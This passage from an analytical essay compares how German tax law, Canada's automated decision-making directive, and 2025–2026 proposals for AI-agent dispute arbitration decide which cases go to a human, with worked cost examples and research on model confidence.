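Tax law has its own rule for sorting individual cases. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, which Haufe reproduces, tax offices may assess a tax, or correct or cancel an assessment, by automation alone unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. They base the decision on the information they hold and what the taxpayer has told them. Guckelberger explains that social law has a parallel rule and that the agency chooses whether to use full automation.

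Suppose a nurse files her income tax return electronically. Her employer has already reported her wages, so the software can compare that figure with hers. It also runs the return through risk filters, which might flag her travel costs because they are twice last year's. An official then examines any flagged item.

Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets minimum requirements for these filters. Even if they flag nothing, the nurse's return may go to an official for a full check, because the tax office must select a sufficient number of cases at random. Officials must also be able to select cases themselves, for example if one knows from other employees' returns that the nurse's hospital runs a free bus. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the filters achieve their purpose.

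Random selection matters more in tax than in a dispute between two parties. In a dispute, the side hurt by a mistake has a reason to object. If tax software accepts an inflated claim for travel, the taxpayer gains and nobody else sees the return. An office that examined only flagged returns would never learn what its filters miss. There is also a constitutional reason. In a 2016 statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, Brandt pointed to rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court against procedural rules that exclude or restrict factual checks of tax returns without regard to the individual case. Such rules conflict with the principle that the tax burden must fall equally on everyone in law and in fact.

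The tax authorities must not publish details of the filters if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If people knew that claims under €500 always passed, they could claim €499. But secrecy also prevents the nurse from finding out why her return did or did not go to a person. It would be harder to defend in a dispute between two parties, where the loser might suspect that the winner had known how to avoid a human adjudicator.

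### The free-text field

A taxpayer can also choose to have an official handle her return. Suppose the nurse spent four months at her sick mother's house and drove to work from there, and no box on the form fits this. If she explains it in a free-text field, an official will handle the return. *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld* (Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys) describes the field as an exception to the 2016 tax reform, which aimed to largely automate assessment and have officials check a return only for a special reason. Section 150(7) of the Fiscal Code requires the tax authorities to provide the field wherever a return could lead to a fully automated assessment.

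The free-text field makes up for much of what section 35a misses. Before the decision, it lets the couple with two flats and the nurse with two routes to work report facts that the software has no place for. The nurse doesn't have to prove that the machine would get her tax wrong. She pays no fee, and unlike a baseball team, she isn't limited to a few challenges. Her request also gives the official the fact that makes her case unusual, so the official knows what to check.

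The field helps only people who realise that their situation is unusual. The woman in the Michigan example would have left such a field empty, because she did not know that the agency would average her wages over the whole quarter. People may also fill in the field when nothing in their return needs an official's attention, which uses up staff time.

In a pilot project in Kassel, Hesse, selected taxpayers receive an automatic tax assessment without having supplied anything beforehand, according to Pappelbaum's *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (2025). VLH, an association that helps employees with their taxes, supports the idea in principle but warns of possible disadvantages for taxpayers. The design creates one such disadvantage, because taxpayers who file no return have no free-text field to fill in. They can tell the tax office about unusual facts it doesn't already know only after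 the machine has produced a result.

### How many returns no official handles

Full automation of income tax cases is still the exception in Germany. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), which contains the federal government's answer to members of parliament, puts the automated share at 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024. In Baden-Württemberg the share rose from 12.61% to 15.93% over the same period, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The state's tax offices completed almost 4.7 million income tax cases in 2024, so about 750,000 of them would have been processed without an official.

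Paper returns make up only a small part of the returns that officials handled. Taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically in 2024. Even if every automated case was an electronic return, about four in five electronic returns went to an official.

Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, says that tax offices often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. An official with so little time may look only at the item the filter flagged and miss an error elsewhere. The automated share therefore measures how often a person took part, but not how thoroughly that person checked.

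It also does not show how many automated assessments were wrong. The random checks could provide that figure if the tax authorities published how often officials changed a randomly selected return and by how much.

The government did publish results for field audits, in which officials examine a business's records. In 2024 they audited 29.6% of large businesses, 18.5% of medium-sized ones, 2.7% of small ones and 0.7% of the smallest. Audits of large businesses brought in about €242,000 each in extra tax on average, and audits of the smallest about €23,000. Germany thus also allocates human attention by the amount of money at stake, but it does this by choosing which businesses to audit rather than through a written threshold for automated assessment. The amounts can't be used as an error rate for automated returns because they cover only businesses that officials audited.

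### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rule covers decisions that require judgment, which Germany's section 35a does not allow to be fully automated. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a federal department uses software to replace or assist human judgment in an administrative decision. It does not apply to software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, so the directive does not govern Canadian tax returns.

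The directive covers systems that only help an official, such as a program that summarises a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility, or one that matches data from several sources. It would therefore apply if a department within its scope used a machine to find the facts and a person to rule. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, exclude software that builds a chronology for a judge without evaluating the evidence.

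Before launching a system, the department completes an online questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

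Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for grants to repair flooded homes. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 90 | 169 |

The total is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department scores 60 points for safeguards, or 78%, it gets no deduction from its risk score. If it scores 62 points, it passes the 80% threshold, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

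The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets different duties for each level. The table shows the duties in the version adopted in 2023.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person intervenes at set points and makes the final decision | As at Level III |
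| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As at Level III |
| Explanation | General, published for common results | Individual, with any refusal or regulatory action | As at Level II | As at Level II |
| Approval of the system | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must offer whatever means of challenging the decision are available to the client.

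In the flood example, two extra points for safeguards remove the need for a person to make the final decision, although the homeowners stand to lose just as much. The deduction is sensible in principle, since a system with good data, an audit trail and a working appeal process may need less human involvement. But because the whole deduction applies at 80% and none of it below, departments just below 80% have a reason to look for two more points. Reaching 80% can move any system with a risk score between roughly 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

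The impact level also depends less on the effect on people than its name suggests. The impact questions account for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system that scored the maximum for decision and impact and zero in the other areas would get 36% and reach only Level II. A real system is unlikely to score zero for data and design, but a simple program with tidy data could be allowed to decide serious matters without a person.

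Another weakness is that the instructions require departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a protection it can't confirm. For questions about risk, though, it can make the score too low. A department that doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong decision would last scores lower than one that knows it would last for years.

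### The 2025 revision

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the changes made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials, and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire now also asks for more detail about systems, algorithms and impacts. The current guidance requires departments to review, update and approve their assessments, and to repeat these steps when a system's function or scope changes.

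*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada's consultation draft, proposed requiring notice at every level, including Level I, and adding accuracy to the tests required before launch, though the final wording may differ. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the machine's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and a client who was refused would learn how officials had used that output. Clients' means of challenging a decision would have to be timely, effective and easy to use.

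Another proposal would have made departments record every time a person overrode the system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to correct problems. The override records would show whether officials ever overrode the system, but not whether they were right to do so.

### Whether departments comply

Departments must publish their assessments on a government website, so outsiders can check the answers for any system that has been assessed. If a system has no published assessment, the department may have broken the directive, or it may have decided for itself that the software does not replace or assist judgment. The government's record of its progress on AI lists revisions and guides but not how many systems comply.

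Mabkhout, using the Canadian directive as an example, writes that government directives are not truly legally binding. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department under the Financial Administration Act, and departments that can't meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception. This makes the directive easier to adapt than a statute, but it gives a person who was refused a grant less to rely on than the Fiscal Code gives a German taxpayer.

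### Sorting decisions, returns and systems

| | Section 35a | German tax returns | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into a mode together | A type of decision | A single return | All decisions made with one system |
| What determines the mode | Whether the law leaves a choice | Risk filters, chance, an official's choice or the taxpayer's note | The system's score for risk and safeguards |
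| When | When lawmakers permit automation | When the return arrives | Before launch and at later reviews |
| What can slip through | New facts under a fixed rule | An unusual return that nobody notices | A grave case in a low-scoring system |

Canada assigns a level to each system, not each case, so a homeowner who could lose $200 and one who could lose her house get the same mode if the same software handles both applications. The 2023 directive also gives neither homeowner a way to ask for a person before the decision. A German tax office can treat two returns differently even when the law and the software are the same, but officials must spend time on every return that a filter, a random draw or a taxpayer sends to them.

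At Level III, Canada's directive would have required a person to make each final decision in Michigan's fraud cases, but many of the state's findings were wrong even when staff had taken part. The duty to explain would probably have helped more for people who received the letter. Germany's random checks would have helped even those who never replied, as long as the official checking a case looked beyond the averaged wages.

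## Proposals for automated arbitration that passes some cases to people

Germany and Canada fix in advance which agency decisions go to a person, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would do the same for disputes between two parties. Software would settle most disputes and pass the rest to people. Most of the proposals concern deals that AI agents make for businesses. An agent could close hundreds of small deals a day, and few would justify paying a human arbitrator if something went wrong. None of the proposals includes results from real disputes, so readers can judge them only as designs.

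*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), short for Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, sets out the most detailed routing rules. Ben Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company that would choose the arbitrators. His text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in March 2027. The current version, 01, dates from September 2026 and covers only deals between businesses in the United States.

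### What a signed log can settle

Suppose the bakery owner's AI agent orders 40 product photographs for $600 from a studio, which also uses an agent. A payment company holds the money until the owner accepts the work. Software logs each step of the job. Each log entry has a digital signature and a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so anyone can detect the change.

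Such a log can prove what an agent did, but not that its principal got what they wanted. Stone therefore separates disputes that code can settle from those that need an arbitrator. Code settles complaints that the log is broken, that an agent's authority had expired, that the recorded times are in an impossible order, that an agent exceeded its instructions, or that an outside data source contradicts the log. These disputes must not go to an arbitrator. Arbitrators decide complaints about quality, unclear instructions, lateness, and work that meets the written terms but is of no use to the buyer.

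This division differs from the one between fact and law. Whether the photographs show the bakery's own bread is a question of fact, but the log doesn't contain the answer, so an arbitrator would decide it.

Some of the disputes that Stone leaves to code are also less clear-cut than they look. A valid signature shows which system wrote an entry, but the entry may still be false. A signed log could record a delivery that never happened, much as Horizon recorded phantom sales. Outside data can be wrong too. If the log shows a delivery on Monday and a courier's database shows Tuesday, someone has to decide which record to believe, and Stone's rule keeps that question from the arbitrators who could weigh the evidence.

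Complaints that an agent exceeded its instructions are also hard to classify. In the April 2026 version, Stone listed them in both classes, and the September version leaves them to code. A program can easily check whether an agent spent more than $600, but not whether it ignored an instruction to order "rustic" photographs. The person who files a dispute chooses its label, and the software must reject or reclassify a filing whose evidence doesn't fit. Stone expects some people to mislabel claims deliberately. The software may therefore have to interpret a complaint before any arbitrator sees it.

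### Why only principals can file

Under ADRP, an agent that notices a problem can only flag it to its own principal, in a short signed message that has no effect on the payment. The principal must file any dispute and pay a fee. A flag expires if the principal does not act within 72 hours for a smaller deal or 14 days for a larger one.

Stone's legal reason is that an agent carries out a deal without being a party to it. The result binds the principal, so the principal should decide whether to contest it. The rule also prevents two badly configured agents from filing thousands of claims against each other before anyone notices.

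The rule is harder on principals who respond slowly. The studio gets its money if nobody objects within 72 hours. Suppose it delivers the photographs on a Friday evening and the bakery owner's agent flags them at once. If she doesn't read the message until Tuesday morning, she is too late to object. Silence counts as approval, as it counted as an admission in Michigan, although she does know that she ordered something.

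She can authorise someone in advance to file for her, such as an outside lawyer or a compliance team. Stone does not require this delegate to be a person, and a software delegate would largely undo the rule. To prevent harassment, he also suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its deals over the previous 30 days. Applied literally, this limit would stop a business with fewer than 200 deals in that period from filing any disputes.

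*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), an earlier draft from the rival company Consulate, instead has agents file claims and submit evidence themselves. The draft expired in April 2026. It has no rule for sending cases to people, but its panels may include both AI and human members, and the parties choose a procedure in their agreement. In one procedure, an expert settles the technical issues before an arbitrator decides the damages. The draft allows, but does not require, an AI to serve as the expert and a person as the arbitrator, which would pair machine fact-finding with a human ruling.

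### Three disputes under ADRP

When a dispute needs an arbitrator, the price of the deal largely determines whether AI or people arbitrate. Disputes over deals of up to $1,000 go to an AI panel, and disputes over more expensive deals go to a human panel. Software picks the panel members at random from SwarmSync's list. A separate tier for deals that complete instantly has no maximum value and allows no disputes.

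| | Broken signature, $600 deal | Poor photographs, $600 deal | Poor photographs, $6,000 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Code | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Time to file | 72 hours | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Time to decide | None given | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Appeal | None described | Within 12 hours, to a larger panel | Within 48 hours, to a larger panel with legal review |

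In the signature dispute, the log entry for the delivery has a signature that doesn't match the key of the studio's agent. The owner files a complaint, a program confirms the mismatch, and she gets her $600 back. But a bad signature shows only that the log is unreliable, and all 40 photographs may be on her computer. If a software fault at the studio caused the mismatch, she gets the photographs free, and the studio can't put its case to an arbitrator. In one of Stone's examples, the buyer's own agent keeps the log, which would give a dishonest buyer a reason to corrupt it.

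In the published code, the program that calculates the payment requires a signed ruling as an input, and only an arbitrator may sign one. Stone also does not explain where the ruling comes from in a dispute that no arbitrator may hear.

In the $600 complaint about quality, the signatures are valid, but the bread in the photographs looks grey. The photographs passed the order's automatic checks, which required 40 files, each at least 3,000 pixels wide. ADRP has two rules that conflict here. One sends a dispute to an arbitrator if the work meets the written terms but is unfit for its purpose, and the other settles the dispute automatically if the work passes every check. If the first rule applies, an AI panel has four hours to decide whether to pay the studio, refund the owner or split the money. An appeal would go to five new arbitrators, apparently also AI, so the case could be decided without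 a person looking at the photographs.

The order for 400 photographs with the same fault is worth $6,000, so the owner has 14 days to file and people decide the case. A mistake would cost ten times as much as before, though the question is no harder. The human panel has only 24 hours. Arbitrators receive 2% of the deal's value, which is $120 here. If they split that, they have little reason to examine all 400 pictures.

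The limit applies to the price of the deal, which can differ greatly from the value at stake. A complaint about one bad photograph in the $6,000 order would also go to people, while a business that loses a major customer because of a faulty $600 order would get an AI panel.

### How to require a person in advance

A buyer can add a check called "human_review_required" to an order for qualities that software can't test, such as whether bread looks appetising. Any dispute then goes to arbitration instead of being settled by the automatic checks. For deals of up to $1,000, the name is misleading because the draft sends these disputes to the tier with AI arbitrators. Each AI panel also has a "curated checker", but Stone does not say whether that is a person.

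A principal who wants a person to handle disputes over a small deal would therefore have to place the deal in the human tier from the start, which the draft appears to allow. Each principal also signs a general dispute policy before its agent begins work, with a field for the boundaries between tiers. The bakery owner might use it to lower the $1,000 limit for all her deals. Stone does not explain what happens if the studio's policy sets a different limit.

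These choices come before the deal, when the owner may not expect a problem. Once she knows that the photographs are grey, the draft gives her no way to ask for a person instead of the AI panel. A German taxpayer, by contrast, can explain an unusual fact in the free-text field after it arises.

### A new question in a cheap case

Stone's own example shows the risk of using price alone to decide who hears a case. A small business wants a hotel room in Portland, Oregon, but the order lists only "Portland", and its agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine. The agent flags the booking and the business files a dispute. An AI panel decides that the order was ambiguous and returns $175 to the business, leaving $75 for the hotel's side.

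A lawyer might have expected the business to bear most of the loss, since its own agent made the mistake and the hotel supplied the room the agent booked. Whether the usual rules about agents apply when the agent is software is arguably a new legal question. Under ADRP, an AI panel gets four hours to answer it because the room was cheap. The answer could matter beyond this $250 dispute, because arbitrators in later cases with similar orders would have to follow the ruling or explain why theirs was different.

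In ADRP, novelty affects how much a losing filer pays but not who decides the dispute. A losing filer forfeits the whole filing fee if the dispute was frivolous, but only half after presenting new evidence. In the hotel example, the business forfeits half because the ambiguity was a real issue, so "novel" seems to mean little more than "not frivolous". Although Stone doesn't propose it, ADRP could also use novelty to choose which disputes go to people. It stores past rulings by type of order, so software could send a dispute to people when it finds no similar ruling.

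### Missed deadlines and enforcement

The draft contradicts itself about what happens if arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of rules gives the buyer a refund, but the text below forbids treating a missed deadline as a silent decision on the merits. The text recommends holding the money and appointing a replacement panel unless the parties have agreed in advance on something else. In April, Stone had not yet included a setting for this in the principal's policy, so the table may be out of date.

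Following the text would be safer than following the table, which would let the bakery owner recover $6,000 on a hopeless claim if the human panel took 25 hours instead of 24. A dishonest buyer could also gain by flooding the panel with evidence or other disputes.

Stone has also become more cautious about the law. In the April version, he wrote that the principal's signed policy made ADRP enforceable under existing law. In September he wrote that enforceability depends on the jurisdiction and the facts, and that vendors must not promise that a court will compel arbitration. If Horton is right that the Federal Arbitration Act covers only decisions by people, the Act would not cover the AI panels. But the winner of a small dispute might never need the Act, because the payment company already holds the money and would pay it out after the ruling, and the loser would have to sue to get it back.

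### Figures without sources

The number of disputes reaching an arbitrator would depend on how well principals write their automatic checks. Stone claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros turn on unclear terms, and that Upwork, Stripe and eBay resolve 60–95% of disputes automatically. He refers to the companies' services only in general terms and cites no study or dataset for either figure, so both are unverified.

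Stone's estimates of how many orders would have good enough checks are no better supported. Two "dissents" give the chance that a typical order would have such checks as 25% and 35–45%. The dissenters, EpistemicAuditor and Archaeologist, appear to be AI agents from a brainstorming session he ran while designing the protocol.

Stone requires a 90-day trial before general release to measure how many disputes the code settles and how often arbitrators miss their deadlines. If fewer than 30% of orders had adequate checks after 30 days, the human-review marker would become mandatory. The trial would be a better guide than the figures from other platforms, although a high rate of automatic settlement could mean only that principals had given up on small claims. It would not test whether the AI panels decide correctly. Stone separately suggests periodically checking a random sample of rulings against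 an independent panel to guard against collusion among arbitrators. These checks could also reveal mistakes.

### Proving which terms the agents accepted

Before anyone can decide whether the photographs are good enough, they need to know what the agents agreed. The American Arbitration Association, which runs the AI Arbitrator for construction disputes, has worked on this problem with the technology company Integra Ledger. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* describes a paper in which the heads of the two organisations ask who is behind an agent's action, on whose behalf it acts, what terms it accepted and how far its authority extends. A second paper, summarised in the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, argues that businesses should build the means to answer such questions now, because courts will otherwise apply doctrines that nobody designed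 for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

The two organisations released the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits, and software attaches a fingerprint of them to the payment. If the studio later produces a different contract, that contract's fingerprint will not match. The protocol can thus settle which document governs the deal without a human fact-finder, but not what "suitable for print" means in that document. The association also says the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable.

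A related specification, Agent Legal Context, has a rule for sending disputes to people. Integra Ledger probably wrote the specification. The draft treats Integra's software as its reference implementation, and some of its text reappears in the Legal Context Protocol, whose website names Integra Ledger as the creator. The association is a steward of the later protocol, but that does not show that it wrote the earlier routing rule.

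Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution* lets a vendor use software to resolve disputes below a value the vendor chooses, such as $1,000. The vendor must disclose this limit in its terms. If a dispute is above the limit or the software fails to resolve it, the parties must be able to take it to a process run by people, such as arbitration at the association. Agents may file disputes for their principals if authorized to.

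Letting the vendor choose the limit is a drawback because the vendor will usually be one of the parties. The studio could set the limit at $50,000 and have its preferred software decide all its customers' disputes. Disclosure helps a buyer whose agent compares terms before ordering, but only if another studio offers better terms. The specification also doesn't define when automated resolution "fails". If the term covers only technical failures, a buyer who gets a clear but wrong answer cannot take the case to a person.

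The later protocol does not prescribe a method of enforcement. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of low-value deals, and describes software that compares what was delivered with what was promised, before or around the time of payment. This could prevent a dispute over receiving 38 photographs instead of 40, but not one over grey bread unless someone had found a way to measure how grey it was.

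### Forethought's sketch

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an April 2026 piece from the research organisation Forethought, covers disputes of all kinds, with no special focus on AI agents. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar call their arbitration scheme "Arbitrarily easy arbitration". They argue that people avoid many worthwhile deals because a dispute would cost too much, so a cheap and neutral adjudicator would make more deals possible.

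In the original bakery dispute, the AI would first read the contract for the website, and the owner and the developer would confirm its interpretation. If they later disagreed, the system would collect the server log and messages, interview both sides and let them add evidence. It would then assess the case under legal precedent, by ordinary morality and from each party's point of view, and simulate a debate where these assessments conflicted. It would choose the fairest result, explain it, and in some versions transfer the money automatically.

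Asking the parties to confirm the contract's meaning is a good idea if they do it before work begins. After a dispute has started, each would confirm only the reading that favours them.

The instruction to find the fairest result is more doubtful. An adjudicator that considered ordinary morality might reduce the $400 deduction for delay, even though the contract fixes the daily sum. The system would consider legal precedent among other views, but the authors do not explain when precedent should prevail.

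The loser could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have the AI reconsider the case in greater depth. A larger fee would bring in human auditors, and the courts would remain the last resort. Cases would therefore reach people at a party's request, with no fixed limit like ADRP's $1,000. The fees could still exclude people with small claims. The proposal also includes checking a sample of decisions, which could find errors that nobody paid to contest.

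### What Forethought's authors concede

In April 2026, the authors said that language models could already perform basic versions of most of these steps, but might lack the judgement to interpret contracts, weigh arguments and explain decisions when the stakes are high. Newer models may do better.

They also concede that AI systems lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the real world. A better model would only partly solve this. If the developer submits a screenshot of a working order form and the owner submits one of a broken form from the same day, both may be genuine, or one may be a forgery. The answer may be on a phone or server that the system cannot examine. They suggest starting with disputes that take place entirely online, where the origin of the evidence is easier to establish.

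The proposed system would also impose a small penalty when it rated a party's evidence as very likely fraudulent. A system that can't reliably choose between conflicting records would sometimes punish the honest party, as MiDAS did when it treated a mismatch in wage records as a sign of deceit. A person should decide on such penalties, even in small cases, because a finding of fraud harms someone more than losing a modest claim does.

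The authors do not think anyone can yet verify that an AI adjudicator is as fair and neutral as the full scheme would need. Even if it were neutral, people would need strong evidence before accepting its decisions on anything important. The authors are also unsure how readily courts would enforce those decisions.

### Running AI alongside ordinary arbitration

The paper proposes building up that evidence through a trial in which an AI receives the same information as a human arbitrator and reaches its own conclusion. Only the arbitrator's decision would count, so no party would lose money because of the AI's mistakes. An organisation like the American Arbitration Association could run the trial.

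The comparison would show how often the AI and the arbitrator disagreed, but not which of them was right. Independent reviewers could assess that by examining the cases where the two disagreed, without knowing who had reached which result. Suppose there were 30 such cases out of 300, and the reviewers sided with the AI in 12 and the arbitrator in 18. If the reviewers were right, the AI made at least 18 errors, or 6%, and the arbitrator at least 12, or 4%. The true numbers could be higher, because both might have accepted the same forged document in some of the other 270 cases.

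A trial of this kind could also make the AI look more capable than it is, because human lawyers and arbitrators would already have requested the missing documents and asked the awkward questions. Forethought's scheme gives that work to the AI, so before the AI sees the complete file, the trial should also have it list the evidence it would request.

### What should send a case to a person

The proposals so far send a case to people because of its value or because a party asks. An anonymous design sketch, *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*, lists seven conditions that would escalate a case automatically.

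| Condition | Nearest rule in ADRP |
|---|---|
| The stakes exceed the AI's authority | Deals above $1,000 go to people |
| A party invokes a right to human review | The buyer can require arbitration in advance, but not always by a person |
| The AI's confidence is too low | None |
| A search finds no similar earlier case | None |
| The rules do not cover the situation | Unclear orders go to an arbitrator, who may be an AI |
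| The result would set an important precedent | None |
| Someone may be trying to manipulate the system | None |

The hotel case would probably have met at least two of these conditions, because there might have been no similar earlier ruling and the result would guide later cases. A $250 dispute could then have reached a person without the value limit being lowered for every other deal.

The conditions are not equally reliable. The AI's confidence is useful only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. MiDAS averaged wages in the same way for everyone, and a similar system could report high confidence in every false accusation. A search for earlier cases can also go wrong by finding one that only looks similar. If it finds a ruling about a hotel booked for the wrong date, the system might miss that nobody has yet ruled on an agent's misreading of its own principal's order.

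Five of the seven conditions depend on the system detecting a problem, which it may fail to do if it has misread the case. A value limit still works then if the value is on record, and so does a party's request if the party has seen the mistake.

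## Value, novelty and request as routing rules

Every scheme described so far has some way of determining whether a person or a machine handles a case, even if nobody designed it as a routing rule.

| Scheme | Who finds the facts | Who rules | What selects the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball challenges | The umpire, or the cameras after a challenge | The umpire, or the cameras after a challenge | A player's request |
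| Post Office prosecutions | Horizon, for the shortfall | A human court | The prosecutor's choice of evidence |
| Michigan fraud findings | MiDAS, sometimes with staff | MiDAS, sometimes with staff; a judge on appeal | The program's referral or the claimant's appeal |
| AAA's AI Arbitrator | AI, with corrections from the parties and the arbitrator | A human arbitrator, starting from an AI draft | Both parties' consent, in simple low-value cases |
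| Arbitrus | Software | Software, with a person's signature | A contract clause |
| German tax returns | Software or an official | Software or an official | Risk filters, chance, an official's choice or the taxpayer's note |
| Canadian agencies | Software, alone or with an official | Software at lower levels, a person at higher ones | The system's risk score |
| ADRP | Code, an AI panel or people | Code, an AI panel or people | The type of complaint and the price of the deal |
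| Forethought's sketch | AI, then human auditors | AI, then human auditors or a court | The loser's request, for a fee |

Requests appear most often in the last column. Only ADRP sets a fixed limit on value. None of these schemes tests each case for novelty, although German administrative law uses the absence of discretion as a rough substitute.

### How much must be at stake to pay for a person

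Invented figures can show how a value limit works. AI alone gets 8% of cases wrong and adds no cost. A hybrid, in which a machine finds the facts and a person rules, gets 6% wrong and costs $120 a case. A person working alone gets 5% wrong and costs $400. If every error costs the full sum in dispute, the average cost of a case is the price of the mode plus its error rate times that sum.

| Sum in dispute | AI-only | Hybrid | Human-only |
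|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $80 | $180 | $450 |
| $6,000 | $480 | $480 | $700 |
| $10,000 | $800 | $720 | $900 |
| $28,000 | $2,240 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $50,000 | $4,000 | $3,120 | $2,900 |

The hybrid makes two fewer errors than AI in every 100 cases, so it is worth $120 when the sum is above $6,000, because 2% of the sum is then more than $120. A person working alone makes one fewer error per 100 cases than the hybrid and costs another $280, which is worth paying when the sum is above $28,000.

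Small changes in the error rates move these limits a lot. If a better model gets only 7% of cases wrong on its own and the hybrid doesn't improve, the lower limit doubles to $12,000. If the person in the hybrid catches so few of the machine's factual errors that the pair also gets 8% wrong, the hybrid is never worth paying for, and human-only beats AI above about $13,300. An institution therefore has to recalculate its limits whenever it changes the model. At these costs, ADRP's $1,000 limit would make sense only if people's error rate were 40 percentage points lower than the AI panel's.

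The calculation treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. A $900 dispute over a deposit falls far below the limit, but $900 may be a tenant's rent for next month. If losing it would lead to an eviction that does $9,000 of harm, the case belongs with the hybrid. Most institutions couldn't assess each party's finances, but they could set lower limits for disputes about housing, wages and benefits. Some well-off tenants would then get more human attention than they need, but that is less harmful than giving poorer tenants too little.

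A value limit also applies to each case separately, but a machine can repeat one error across thousands of cases. Suppose an online marketplace has 10,000 disputes of $300 each. AI gets 800 wrong, which costs the parties $240,000. Having people decide all of them would cost $4 million and prevent only $90,000 of those losses, so leaving them to AI seems right. But suppose half of the 800 errors come from a single fault, such as misreading European dates. People could decide a random sample of 100 cases for $40,000, and about four of those would contain the fault. If the reviewers recognised the pattern, fixing the fault would save $120,000. A value limit therefore works best alongside random checks of the cases below it.

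### What changes when a case is new

Suppose that in new cases AI errs 25% of the time, the hybrid 15% and a person alone 8%. The hybrid is then better than AI for disputes worth more than $1,200, and a person alone is better than the hybrid for those worth more than $4,000. A $5,000 dispute should therefore go to a person alone if it is new, but to AI if it is routine.

Often nobody knows whether a case is new. On the same figures, AI alone is cheapest for that $5,000 dispute only if the chance that the case is new is below 5%, and human-only is cheapest if the chance is above about 77%. In between, the hybrid costs least on average because it does fairly well whether or not the case is new. An institution that can't reliably identify new cases therefore has a reason to pair machine fact-finding with a human ruling even in disputes somewhat below its ordinary limit.

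The hybrid's performance also depends on what is new about the case. In the Portland hotel case, the log and the order established what had happened, and only the legal question was new. A machine could find those facts and leave a person to decide who bears the loss. The hybrid should do better in such a case than one would expect from the 15% figure. It should do worse when the facts fit no known pattern, because the machine may not recognise which of them matter.

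### Confidence as a signal

Two lines of machine learning research address when a system should hand over a case. In selective prediction, a model abstains when its answer seems unreliable. In learning to defer, a policy chooses between the model's answer and that of an expert, who may be a person or another model. Under the basic condition given in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking the expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

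Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, applies a similar rule to legal cases. A machine should decide alone if its chance of error is no greater than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. With a $400 review and a $10,000 dispute, the limit is 4%. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs in 5% of cases, the limit rises to 9%.

The rule needs a machine that can estimate its chance of error. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimate from the facts of 200 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A statistical filter sent the uncertain cases to review. These made up 49% of the cases for Opus and 41% for GPT-5.5, and contained about 68% of each model's errors. Picking the same number of cases at random would have caught 49% and 41% of the errors, so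 the models' confidence was informative but far from sufficient.

Saka also built a stricter system, which used word frequencies rather than a language model. It decided only 14% of the cases and was right in 96.8% of those. About 90% of the cases in that test involved a violation, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right about as often. For the rarer outcome, no violation, the system missed its accuracy target in 46% of test runs because it had too few examples to set a reliable threshold.

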